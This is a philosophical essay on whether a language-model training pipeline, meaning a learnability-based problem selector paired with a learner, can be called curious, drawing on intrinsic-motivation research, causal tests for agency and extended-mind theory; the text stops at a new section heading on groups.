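The usual diagram of a learning agent has two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which returns its new state and a reward, a number that scores the agent's latest action. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The critic, which computes the reward, is inside the environment box. For a backgammon program, the critic might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

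This picture is misleading for an animal, because the animal's brain works out how rewarding food is, partly from how hungry the animal is. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez therefore split the environment into an external environment, which is the world around the animal, and an internal environment, which is inside the animal. The internal environment contains the critic, memories, accumulated knowledge and bodily conditions such as blood sugar. It receives sensations from the outside world and sends states and rewards to the agent. The agent sends back decisions, which the internal environment turns into actions. In their diagram, a larger box labelled "organism" encloses the internal environment and the agent.

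In the new diagram, "agent" refers to one component, which Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes as the part of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. Its actions can include releasing a hormone or adjusting a setting elsewhere in the system, as well as movements. The critic is outside the agent so that the agent does not completely control its own reward. Barto adds that one organism might contain many such agents, each with its own reward signal.

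Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. When the light or sound changes, the critic gives a reward proportional to 1 minus the probability that the program's model had assigned to that change. A change with a predicted probability of zero earns the full reward, and one with a predicted probability of 90% earns a tenth of it. The program therefore repeats a new trick until it can predict the result, and then moves on. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on, which takes 14 actions from the starting state. In a further test, two programs with no prior knowledge of this task received a reward whenever the monkey cried out. The one that also received the reward for surprise learned to set off the monkey much more easily, because it picked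 up the simpler skills along the way.

The program as a whole is a better candidate for being curious than any of its components. It registers what it can't yet predict, acts because of that and learns from the result, and no single component does all three. The agent component learns to increase the numbers it receives, and with a different critic it would learn backgammon. The critic measures surprise but never acts.

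The same is true of Sony's robot, whose critic rewards learning progress. If we draw the boundary around the reward-learning component alone, no robot of this kind is curious. Anyone who calls the robot curious has accepted the organism's wider boundary, so they can't rule out the pipeline just because the learnability score comes from outside the learner.

### Whether the selector is the learner's critic

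One could redraw the pipeline in the same way, with the learner as the agent and the selector as a critic in its internal environment. The selector resembles a critic in some respects, since it lies outside the component that learns and the learner can't set the score directly. The score also depends on how well the learner currently performs, and Barto explicitly allows reward signals to depend on an agent's own memories, predictions or *policy* (its rule for choosing actions).

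But the pipeline already has a critic, the checker. The learner receives the checker's marks as reward, but not the learnability score. The score determines which problem comes next, a decision that the agent makes in the organism diagram. In choosing problems, the selector looks more like an agent with a small critic of its own, and the learner looks like part of that agent's environment. The pipeline would then resemble an organism with two agents, one that seeks uncertain results and one that seeks correct answers. Barto's diagram allows two agents, but something has to make them parts of one organism.

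Barto relies on a common-sense notion of where an organism ends and admits that the edge may be hard to define. The boundary can't depend on a body of flesh or metal, because the playroom program had neither, and its eye and hand existed only in a simulation. Kaplan and Oudeyer also move away from seeing a robot as a fixed body that runs interchangeable programs. They distinguish the *kernel*, a general program that explores and learns, from the *envelope*, the body or space that it happens to control.

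The playroom program did have a world outside itself to explore. If the problems, the answer key and the checker are all inside the pipeline, it is hard to see what the pipeline could be exploring. The analogy works better if the problems and the facts about their answers count as the outside world. The checker then works like a sense organ when it detects whether an answer is right, and like a critic when it issues the reward.

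An animal's critic also lasts as long as the animal. Barto notes that the internal environment even passes nearly unchanged from one generation to the next, and Singh and colleagues want a motivational system that nobody has to redesign for each new problem. The learnability score has this generality, since the same formula works for mathematics and programming. But when training ends, engineers can release the learner without the selector. If the pipeline is curious at all, its curiosity ends then. This doesn't rule out curiosity during training, since the robot's runs on the play mat lasted only hours.

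The parts of an animal also succeed or fail together. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis simulate how evolution might shape a critic. Their artificial animal lives on a six-by-six grid with two boxes that can contain food, and its fitness is the amount it eats in its lifetime. They tried 54,000 reward functions, which could reward the animal for the state of the boxes as well as for being full. They scored each function by how much the animals that learned from it ate, so a critic did well only if those animals did.

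Engineers do something similar when they keep the selectors that produce the most accurate learners. But after a failed run, they can delete the learner and use the same selection rule with the next learner. A trained selector depends more on its learner, because the learner's results shape the selector's weights, but engineers can still save one and discard the other. This separability is the most serious of the three differences, because it suggests that the selector and the learner are separate things that people have temporarily connected. Whether such a connection could still make them one mind is part of the debate about extended minds.

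### Internal and intrinsic motivation

With the wider boundary, the learnability score comes from inside the system. Under the distinction Oudeyer and Kaplan draw in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, that isn't enough to make the pipeline intrinsically motivated. They use *internal* and *external* for where a reward originates, inside or outside the organism, and *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* for what kind of reward it is.

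Their example is a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by their parents has an external, extrinsic motive. One who works because good results will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, since nobody else supplies the reward, but it is still extrinsic because the child does the homework for the sake of the job. A child who finds the mathematics as much fun as a video game has a motive that is both internal and intrinsic.

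Oudeyer and Kaplan, building on Berlyne's work, define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information is about. A search for surprises of any sort fits this definition, but a search for water doesn't, because it depends on what particular sensor readings mean. Psychologists usually explain intrinsic motivation as doing something for its own sake, which Oudeyer and Kaplan think can become circular.

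Oudeyer and Kaplan don't discuss problem selectors, but their two distinctions apply differently to the learnability score. Whether the score is internal or external depends on the boundary, since it comes from outside the learner but inside the pipeline. Whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic doesn't depend on the boundary in the same way. The formula p(1 − p) uses only the spread of the learner's results, whatever the problem is about. Pass rates of one in eight and seven in eight earn the same score, so if the checker swapped its labels for right and wrong, every learnability score would stay the same. The learner's reward would reverse, because it depends entirely on which answers people have specified as correct. That reward is therefore extrinsic, although it is just as internal to the pipeline as the score is.

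In Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology, the learnability score most closely resembles a preference for intermediate novelty. Their formula gives the highest reward at one chosen level of error and less on either side. They object that an engineer has to choose the level, and that one level may not suit every activity. They prefer to reward progress, which avoids the problem. The learnability score needs no tuning because its peak always falls at one half, but it stays there regardless of how much the learner gains from those problems.

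The score fits less neatly in another respect, because Oudeyer and Kaplan's competence-based definition of interest refers to goals that the system has set itself. A learner that receives its problems from a selector sets no goals, but the pipeline as a whole does choose them, though only from a set that people have prepared.

Barto and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. They point out that an animal generates all its reward signals internally, including the ones for food, so an internal origin doesn't set curiosity apart. They propose a continuum based on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproductive success. Eating contributes directly, whereas play contributes later and less reliably. In a training run, accuracy on the final test could stand in for reproductive success. Correct answers would then be close to the extrinsic end,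 and work on half-solved problems would be further from it.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

The organism diagram doesn't help much in finding an agent in a system that nobody has labelled. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for this, defining an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size may block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

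Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

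0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left gives the mouse only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese, so it goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, because aiming left then usually takes it right.

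The mouse needs a chance to find out about these changes, so Kenton and colleagues imagine each change lasting over many trials and compare the mouse's choices after it has finished adapting. Further experiments reveal its goal. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to the cheese as well, which shows that it was adapting because of what its choice could bring about.

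The test is less clear-cut for machines. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before and fails the test. The thermostat and the process that created it pass when considered together, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a reinforcement learning training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that the finished policy generally is not, because its weights are frozen and it can't adapt. A frozen language model may be a partial exception. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because we can tell them about a change, and a language model may also act differently when its input describes one.

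### The causal test applied to selectors and pipelines

Kenton and colleagues do not apply their test to problem selectors, but it is easy to extend to them. Suppose engineers change the update rule so that the learner no longer learns from problems it solves about half the time, but now learns from problems it nearly always fails. A curious system should eventually change which problems it practises.

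A fixed filter such as Foster's would fail this test. It picks different problems in each round because the pass rates change, but its rule for picking them stays the same, much as a thermostat switches on and off without changing its setting. It would keep supplying half-solved problems. The engineers would probably notice and replace it, so the filter and the engineers together would pass the test, but only because the engineers adapted.

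The trained selector of Mahrooghi and colleagues predicts a score for each of a random set of candidate questions. It usually picks the question with the highest score, but occasionally picks at random to keep covering the whole dataset. The learner then attempts the question, and the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the measured pass rate, becomes a new training target for the selector. If someone swapped in a learner that was good at algebra and bad at geometry, the selector's predictions would change, and so would its choices. The selector works much like a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. Kenton and colleagues show that their method classifies a bandit algorithm as an agent, so the selector should also be one while it is still learning.

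The selector's goal, however, is uncertain results rather than learning. Under the altered update rule, the half-solved problems would stay half-solved, so their targets would stay high and the selector would keep choosing them. The engineers could also have the learner attempt the selector's problems, to supply the selector's targets, but train the learner only on other problems drawn at random. The selector would go on choosing in the same way, even though its choices no longer affected what the learner learned. It would resemble a mouse that keeps responding to the cheese after its choices have stopped affecting where it ends up.

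A selector that kept measuring improvement would be better at detecting a change to the learner's update rule. The short trial run of Zhou and colleagues would detect a change made before the trial but not one made later, because they fix each problem's basic weight before the main training. Sony's robot would detect a change at any time, because an activity stops attracting the robot once the robot's errors on it stop falling.

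The whole pipeline passes the test of Kenton and colleagues because, if the checker began to reward different answers, training would produce a learner that gave those answers. The pipeline is therefore an agent whose goal is correct answers. This alone doesn't make it curious, since the same would be true if it drew its problems at random. To show curiosity, it would have to adapt its choice of problems to what the learner can learn from, and a filter based on p(1 − p) doesn't do this.

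This standard may be too strict, since under the conditions of Amayuelas and colleagues a robot that seeks out error can also count as curious, even if it is stuck in front of a television showing static. Anyone who calls that robot curious can't use this test to exclude the pipeline. The test can exclude both if a curious system must seek learning itself, not just something that usually accompanies it.

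### How many agents there are

The test can also identify more than one agent. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an actor-critic design, in which an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic. This critic predicts reward, whereas the one in the organism diagram issues it. The actor's goal is to follow the advice, and the critic's goal is to make the advice match the actual reward. Because their goals differ, the test classifies them as two agents. A coarser model that leaves out the advice contains only one agent, which acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this model as equally accurate but less detailed.

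They also describe a mistaken model that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as mere machinery. The critic's only goal is accurate prediction, so this model wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the world. Someone who looked only at the selector or only at the learner could make a similar mistake about the pipeline, because the selector chooses the problems, favouring those with uncertain results, but only the learner gets better.

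By the same reasoning, a trained selector and a learner are two agents in a detailed model and may be one in a coarser model. Giving them the same goal is not enough to make them one agent. The method does merge agents that share a goal, but Kenton and colleagues consider this an error. In their example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to work out, and both aim at the same outcome. The method classes them as a single agent, although they are clearly two.

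### Agency and the choice of frame

The number and location of agents in a system thus depend on which variables a model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three models of a thermometer, none of which is wrong. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the decision lies in the blueprint. If it leaves out the blueprint, the decision lies in the making of the thermometer. If it leaves out only the accuracy, the blueprint is a decision again, but the goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

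Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency without first choosing a *reference frame*, a set of commitments about what to count. They take four properties of agency from earlier work and argue that each depends on such a choice. Satinder Singh, who helped draw the organism diagram, is a co-author.

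The first property is individuality, which requires a boundary. When a person explores with a stick, the boundary can include or exclude the stick. In a program, it might enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers. For a training run, it might enclose the learner alone, the learner and the selector, the full pipeline, or the pipeline and its engineers.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall being knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues rely on the point that what counts as the source depends on which variables the model includes. In a model of a single run, the selector is the source of the choice of problems. If the model also includes the design of the software, the source is whoever wrote the selection rule.

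The third property is having goals, but anything can seem to have one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as aiming for that temperature, and a rock as aiming to roll downhill. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. Dennett, for example, suggests attributing goals when doing so helps explain behaviour. A selector's choices fit several possible goals equally well, including "find half-solved problems", "avoid wasted updates" and "teach the learner".

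Finally, an agent adapts, and observers have to decide which changes count as adapting. Some may count a fixed policy as adapting because it responds differently to different inputs, while others may require its response to the same input to change. Foster's filter adapts only in the first sense. It failed Kenton and colleagues' test because they use the second, stricter sense.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

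Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. If the choices are arbitrary in the ordinary sense, whether the pipeline is curious depends only on how we decide to describe it. But the examples they give show only that several frames are possible. The choice would be arbitrary if there were no good reason to prefer one frame to another, and they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible, mentioning predictive or explanatory power as one possibility. Speed also depends on a frame, since a seated train passenger is still relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion.

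*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this more moderate view. It defines an agent relative to choices about what counts as outside the system, how coarsely to describe the system and how long to observe it. The paper denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect", because it compares systems under matched choices. A comparison between the robot and the training run would therefore need to make these choices in the same way for both. Counting the robot's critic as inside the system but the selector as outside would decide in advance that the selector is not part of the agent.

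Others want to remove the observer from the definition. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for the start of an action within the system itself, in laws that apply to the agent only at a coarse level of description. It describes this approach as more promising than Dennett's, and it requires an agent to determine its own goals or norms. This definition would give a firmer boundary, but it does little to help compare the pipeline with the robot. Engineers wrote the pipeline's learnability score and the robot's reward for learning progress, so a strict reading of the requirement would exclude both systems.

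For questions about curiosity, the most defensible boundary for a training run includes the parts that register what the learner can't yet do, choose problems because of it and change as a result, but leaves out the people who designed them. A boundary around the learner alone is too narrow because it leaves out whatever chooses the problems. A boundary that includes the engineers is too wide. Evolution created the rat, and we call the rat curious without calling evolution curious. Kenton and colleagues have reason to include the process that creates a system, because they want to detect goal-directed behaviour wherever it comes from.

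The boundary also has to cover enough time, because the pipeline can be curious only over a stretch of training long enough for the learner to master some of its problems. In a single round, the selector scores some problems and the learner's weights change slightly, but no problem's score has time to fall as the learner masters it. Over the whole run, scores rise and fall as the learner improves. After the run, the learner is frozen and the selector no longer chooses problems.

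Once the boundary is chosen, the answer still depends on facts about the pipeline. A filter based on p(1 − p) follows the same rule whether the boundary encloses the filter alone or the whole pipeline. Under any boundary that excludes the engineers, the filter does not respond to a change in what the learner can learn from.

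## When separate parts make up one mind

A boundary around a training run may enclose parts that don't form a single system. Engineers can easily separate a selector from its learner, which adds to this worry. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when separate parts make up one mind, or at least one cognitive system, meaning one that perceives, remembers, reasons or learns. They were thinking of people, tools and committees, so any verdict on a selector or a learner extends their tests to a new case.

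The same problem can arise with two people in a library. Ana writes questions on slips of paper, and Ben looks up the answers and tries to remember them. Each evening Ben takes a quiz several times. Ana never hears the answers and sees only how often Ben got each question right. She writes the next day's questions about topics where his results were mixed. Over a month, her questions move from easy topics to hard ones, and each topic disappears once Ben has mastered it. Both of them do this only for the pay. From outside, the pair behaves like one curious reader, but Ana does all the choosing and only Ben learns about the topics.

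### Notebooks, implants and the parity principle

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the head. It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so they see no good reason to treat it differently.

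Their general rule, the parity principle, is that if something outside the head does what we would readily call cognitive inside the head, it is part of the cognitive process. If the learner's own network contained a module that scored the learner's past results and proposed the next problem, we would count that module as part of how the learner directs its practice, just as we count the knowledge gain assessor as part of Sony's robot. By the parity principle, the real selector counts too, even though it runs in separate software.

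The selector passes this test partly because its job is described so loosely. "Choosing practice by past results" fits both the selector and the robot's assessor, but "tracking whether errors are falling" fits the assessor and not a filter based on p(1 − p). Critics of the parity principle have also complained that it describes causal roles too coarsely in human cases.

Clark and Chalmers's second argument concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Four features support this conclusion: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he trusts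 them automatically, and he consciously accepted them when he wrote them down. Clark and Chalmers doubt that the fourth is necessary.

The selector resembles Otto more than the learner does, because the learner only attempts the problems it receives and doesn't look anything up. In Foster's pipeline, the selector uses the learner's results in every round, gets them easily and uses them without checking them, so the first three features are present. But Otto already wants to see the exhibition, and the notebook supplies a belief that combines with that desire. If the selector is a simple filter, it has no desires or beliefs of its own for the learner's results to combine with. The argument shows how an existing mind might grow, but the pipeline may not contain a mind to begin with.

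Clark and Chalmers also make a claim that doesn't depend on a prior owner. They say a person and a tool can form a *coupled system* that counts as a cognitive system in its own right. Both parts actively shape what the system does, and removing the tool lowers the system's competence much as removing part of the brain would. The pipeline has these features during training, and Foster's learner improved more slowly without its selector.

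In a variant of the notebook case, Twin Otto is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards, but his notebook has the wrong address, so he walks to 51st Street. Two learners with identical weights could likewise have different selectors, one that favours half-solved problems and one that favours problems the learner always fails. They would practise different things from the next round on. This suggests that if either pipeline has preferences, the difference between their preferences lies in the selector, outside the learner.

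On this view, it matters less that the selector and learner are easy to separate. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognitive resources must be portable, while tools are easily lost. They reply that the important thing is reliable availability when the resource is needed, and that brains also lose abilities temporarily in sleep or drunkenness. If people could plug an extra memory module into their brains, its work would be cognitive while it was plugged in. A selector that runs in every round is reliably available in this sense until training ends.

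The theory that curiosity is a desire to know raises the question of whether desires, like beliefs, can extend beyond the person who has them. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals may hold some of that customer's beliefs, and that this might even be an extended desire. But the customer is still the one who wants the food. If Ben wanted to find things out, Ana's slips could similarly record what he wanted to know. In the paid version he doesn't, and the slips alone can't give him that desire.

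### Coupling is not constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which means inferring that something is part of a thinker merely because it interacts closely with one. They mock this inference by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and attribute to Clark the answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle also interact closely with it, by making it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle.

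Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition consists of particular kinds of causal process involving *nonderived content*, meaning content that doesn't come from a social convention. Unlike a stop sign, a thought about a tree doesn't get its meaning from an agreement between people.

The problems and the answer key in a pipeline are written in words and symbols, so their content is derived. The learnability score is harder to classify. Engineers chose the formula, but the learner's results, rather than any convention, make one question's score high and another's low. The score then controls what happens next. Whether this is enough for nonderived content depends on which theory of content is right, and the same uncertainty applies to the record of errors in Sony's robot. So this requirement gives no reason to treat the pipeline and the robot differently.

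Adams and Aizawa also argue that tools are too varied for a single science of "brains plus tools". DVD players, cameras and radios all process information, but they do it differently from brains and from one another. Similarly, a selector can be one line of arithmetic, a small trained predictor or a large language model, so "selector plus learner" may be no more of a natural category than "brain plus tool". A narrower category, such as systems that use measured progress to decide what to practice, might have its own laws, but it would include the robot and only some pipelines.

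In a reply published in the same book, Andy Clark says the joke about the pencil misunderstands what coupling is meant to explain. Coupling is meant to explain when a notebook becomes part of a larger system that thinks, not how the notebook itself could think. Similarly, a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think there is a spiral in front of the monkey, but it is still part of the system that sees the spiral. Clark adds that even if only some things can be parts, something like coupling must still determine which system a given part belongs to.

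Given Clark's point, finding no curiosity in the selector or the learner alone doesn't show that the pipeline isn't curious. But the neuron in his example belongs to a monkey, which everyone already agrees can see, whereas nobody has established that the pipeline as a whole is curious.

The disagreement partly concerns the difference between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition, which are easy to confuse. Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, draws attention to this distinction, which Adams and Aizawa make. A cognitive system could include a part in which no cognition takes place. A selector might be such a part, supplying problems to a learner that did all the thinking. The pipeline would then be one system, but this alone wouldn't make its way of choosing problems a form of interest.

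In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they think cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system engages in meaningful activity for which it takes responsibility as a whole. A pipeline corrects some of its own mistakes, because the checker marks wrong answers and the update rule makes them less likely. But if the answer key contains an error, a basic pipeline can't detect it and trains the learner to repeat it, so the pipeline falls short of any demanding standard of responsibility. Ana and Ben could notice a misprint in a book, but neither has much reason to care about it.

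### Rupert's persisting system

Robert Rupert wants to explain what holds a mind together without assuming where the mind is. Psychologists learn a great deal by testing the same people with different materials. Rupert argues in *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019) that the best explanation for their success is a stable, integrated system inside each person. Once we accept that this system exists, we can usually explain tool use as the system interacting with a tool. Adding a second, larger system made of person and tool then explains nothing more.

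By the same reasoning, the learner is a system and the selector is part of its surroundings. The learner's state explains which problems it solves, and the stream of well-chosen problems explains why it improves so quickly. This account is complete, but it explains the continued move towards harder problems entirely by the relation between the learner and its surroundings, which is where a defender of the view that the pipeline is curious would look for curiosity.

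Rupert doesn't rule out larger systems on principle. He offers a measure of integration that ignores location, based on how likely some mechanisms are to contribute to a behaviour when others are contributing. When a person avoids obstacles by sight, for example, the mechanism that detects edges and the one that works out shape from shading nearly always contribute together. A mechanism for controlling movement also contributes without them, as when the person crosses a familiar room in the dark. With a fourth mechanism, which judges distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, there are 50 such probabilities for this one behaviour. Rupert's procedure ranks the probabilities, keeps the high ones, and counts how often each mechanism appears among them across all forms of intelligent behaviour. The mechanisms with high counts make up the cognitive system.

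This favours parts that work in many combinations, because Rupert takes flexibility to be the central feature of intelligence. A tool with one use scores well for that use and badly overall. Suppose a learner attempts a million mathematics problems in training, all picked by the selector, and nine million more after its release. Whenever the selector helps solve a problem, so does the learner, which gives a probability of 1. But when the learner helps solve a problem, the probability that the selector does too is only 0.1. If the released model also writes letters and summarises reports, the selector contributes directly to none of that work, so over the model's whole life the selector is a special-purpose tool.

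Counting only the training run changes the result, because both parts then contribute every time. But Rupert says the measure is unreliable for a subject that has shown only a narrow range of intelligent behaviour, and a pipeline that only practises mathematics is such a subject. A selector that directed practice in mathematics, programming and web research, alongside a changing set of tools and checkers, would have a better claim to be part of the same cognitive system as the learner. Rupert allows that a phone could become part of someone's cognitive system if it contributed in this way to many kinds of behaviour.

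Rupert's measure also handles the end of training. If a mechanism falls out of use while its former partners stay active, the probability that it contributes when they do falls towards zero. Rupert later refined the measure to consider what each mechanism would do in realistic alternative situations, so a mechanism that is idle but ready for use can stay in the system. A selector that isn't connected to the released model isn't ready for use, so it drops out.

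Rupert doesn't require the parts to affect each other. Two mechanisms may be closely correlated because of a common cause, just as two donors who have never met may tend to give to a charity at the same times. Many people would instead look for unity in how the parts influence one another.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

The learner's results alter the selector's choices, and those choices alter the learner. This mutual influence is not enough to show that they form one mind. Krickel points out in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired, yet neither is a component of the other.

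The philosopher Carl Craver's test of *mutual manipulability*, which Krickel examines, instead compares a part with the whole. The part's activity must take place within the whole system's activity, and changing either one must change the other.

In one experiment, people copying a pattern of coloured blocks kept glancing back at the original instead of memorising it. The task changed how their eyes moved, and when experimenters made them keep their gaze on one spot, they took much longer to finish. The task and the eye movements therefore affected each other. Gravity doesn't meet this two-way condition, because it affects people as they copy but doesn't change when they start copying.

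In *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) apply the criterion to something outside an animal's body. Swimming fish shed small whirlpools from their fins and tails, and species differ in how well they use them for thrust. When researchers put artificial whirlpools in the water, fish kept swimming steadily with less muscular effort. The swimming and the whirlpools affect each other, so Gillett and colleagues are willing to count the whirlpools as components of the fish's propulsion.

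The behaviour to explain is the pipeline's steady movement towards harder problems as the learner masters easier ones. This movement stops if engineers randomise the selector's choices or freeze the learner's weights. Conversely, restarting the process with a different stock of problems changes both the selector's choices and the updates to the weights. Both parts therefore pass the test. A preset schedule like the one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* passes less clearly, because it responds to the learner only occasionally.

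This test for what counts as part of a system is still too easy to pass. Craver himself notes that a person's heart would count as part of the mechanism for completing words, since stopping the heart ends the task and a torturous enough task changes the heartbeat. The pipeline's electricity supply also passes, because cutting the power stops the training and heavier training draws more power. One remedy is to require that a part have fine control over what the system does. The electricity supply would then fail, because varying the power can slow or stop a run, but only the selector can shift practice from fractions to geometry.

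Krickel finds this remedy insufficient, because the arm movements of the people copying blocks also give fine control, yet nobody thinks that moving an arm extends cognition beyond the brain. She proposes counting a component as cognitive only if it is needed in every version of a task that exercises the same general ability. Arm movements fail this test because people could describe the blocks aloud while a computer placed them. For the ability to direct practice towards what one can learn, the test would exclude the mathematics checker, since Sony's robot has that ability and uses its own sensors instead. Every version still includes some process of selection. However, Krickel compares only systems of the same type, and it is unclear whether a robot and a training run belong to one type.

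Philosophers also dispute whether the test is coherent. Critics say that nobody can change what a whole does without directly changing some of its parts, so an experiment can never isolate the whole's effect on its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich revised the account in response in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, and Baumgartner and Casini argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the revision fails. Krickel's solution is to divide the whole behaviour into stages and ask whether an earlier stage affects the part and the part affects a later stage. A training run already comes in rounds. The learner's state after round nine affects the selection in round ten, which affects the learner in round eleven, so the pipeline passes this version fairly easily.

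A more serious limit is that the test starts from a behaviour everyone accepts as cognitive, such as copying a pattern from memory. Applied to this pipeline, it can show that the selector is a working part of the training, which nobody doubted, but not that the training is something one mind does.

### Teachers, pupils and scaffolding

A teacher and a single pupil have separate minds, even though they influence each other week after week. The pupil's marks determine the next worksheet, which determines what the pupil learns next. The teacher and pupil also pass Craver's fuller test, because both contribute to the lesson as a whole. If the teacher sets different exercises, the lesson changes, and if the lesson turns to a new subject, both teacher and pupil do different things. Close, continuous two-way influence is therefore not enough to make one mind.

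*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* gives such influence more weight, arguing that in some dynamic systems, continuous causation in both directions is itself a form of constitution. A defender of this view has to explain why the teacher and the pupil, who also influence each other, are not one mind. The pauses between worksheets don't seem enough to explain this, because a pipeline also works in rounds, and a tutor who watched every pencil stroke would still be a separate person.

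Comparing the pipeline to a teacher and pupil doesn't prove that it is two things. We count two minds in a classroom partly because the teacher has a mind apart from her role in the lesson. She has other pupils and opinions about the syllabus, and she could decide to stop teaching. A filter based on p(1 − p) only selects problems, so the main reason for treating it as a second mind is missing. But this makes the filter more like a worksheet than a teacher, and a worksheet doesn't become part of the pupil's mind just because it has no mind of its own.

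Scaffolding is a better name for this kind of help. In *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010), the philosopher Kim Sterelny stresses that people build much of their own informational environment by making tools and gathering resources that support intelligent action. Sterelny accepts that there are extended minds but treats them as extreme cases of scaffolding. A resource comes closest to being part of a mind when it is highly reliable, fitted to one individual and used by nobody else. Otto's notebook has all three features, while a public library is reliable but shared, and isn't fitted to any one reader.

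On Sterelny's view, there need be no exact point at which a selector stops supporting a mind and becomes part of it, but a trained selector is closer to being part of it than a fixed one. Foster's fixed filter is reliable and serves one learner at a time, but its formula would work unchanged for any other. The trained selector of Mahrooghi and colleagues adapts to the learner whose results it receives, so it is more like a notebook that its owner has filled over the years. The problems and the answer key are ordinary scaffolding, prepared by many people and available for many models.

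Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, objects that some cases of extended mind don't fit these dimensions. She argues that the most important resources are the ones that build brains. In early emotional development, one person gives another this kind of support, and each influences the other at the same time, though unequally. A selector also helps build the learner, because it determines which problems change the learner's weights. If helping to build a mind were enough to be part of it, the selector would be part of the learner's mind, but a good teacher would also be part of the pupil's. We would have to either accept that conclusion about teachers or add a further condition.

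### Feelings that involve more than one thing

Beliefs in a notebook are only a partial guide to curiosity, because curiosity motivates as well as informs. Krueger and Szanto's *Extended Emotions* surveys work on whether emotions can extend as Clark and Chalmers claim beliefs do. Some philosophers hold that an emotion can include things outside the body, and others that several people can share a single emotion.

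In *Extended Emotion*, Carter, Gordon and Palermos reach the first conclusion by combining the extended mind with theories in which cognition is central to emotion. If fear partly consists of judging something dangerous, and a judgement can extend beyond the body, then fear can too. The argument suits curiosity quite well, because curiosity depends on some record of what one doesn't know. If a student kept that record in a notebook, and followed it as faithfully as Otto follows his, the notebook might be part of the student's curiosity.

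Krueger (2014) uses research on music and emotion regulation to support one form of the view that emotions extend into a person's environment, but is sceptical of a more radical form. Colombetti and Roberts extend the idea from passing emotions to moods, temperaments and character traits. Their version could apply to curiosity as a lasting tendency. A person might be reliably curious only with the help of certain books, friends or routines, and these would then be part of what makes the person curious.

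In cases like these, someone has the emotion and something else forms part of it. The pipeline has no counterpart to that person unless the selector or the learner already has an interest of its own. The idea of an emotion shared by several people doesn't obviously help, because it also starts with individuals who can feel. An argument that the pipeline has an interest-like state spread across its parts must rest on the state's function, with one part registering what the learner can't yet do and another part learning. The work on extended emotion doesn't rule this out, and it makes the idea that one affective state can depend on several parts less strange. But it contains no example in which the parts had no feelings or motives beforehand.

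### Groups that hold views and pursue questions

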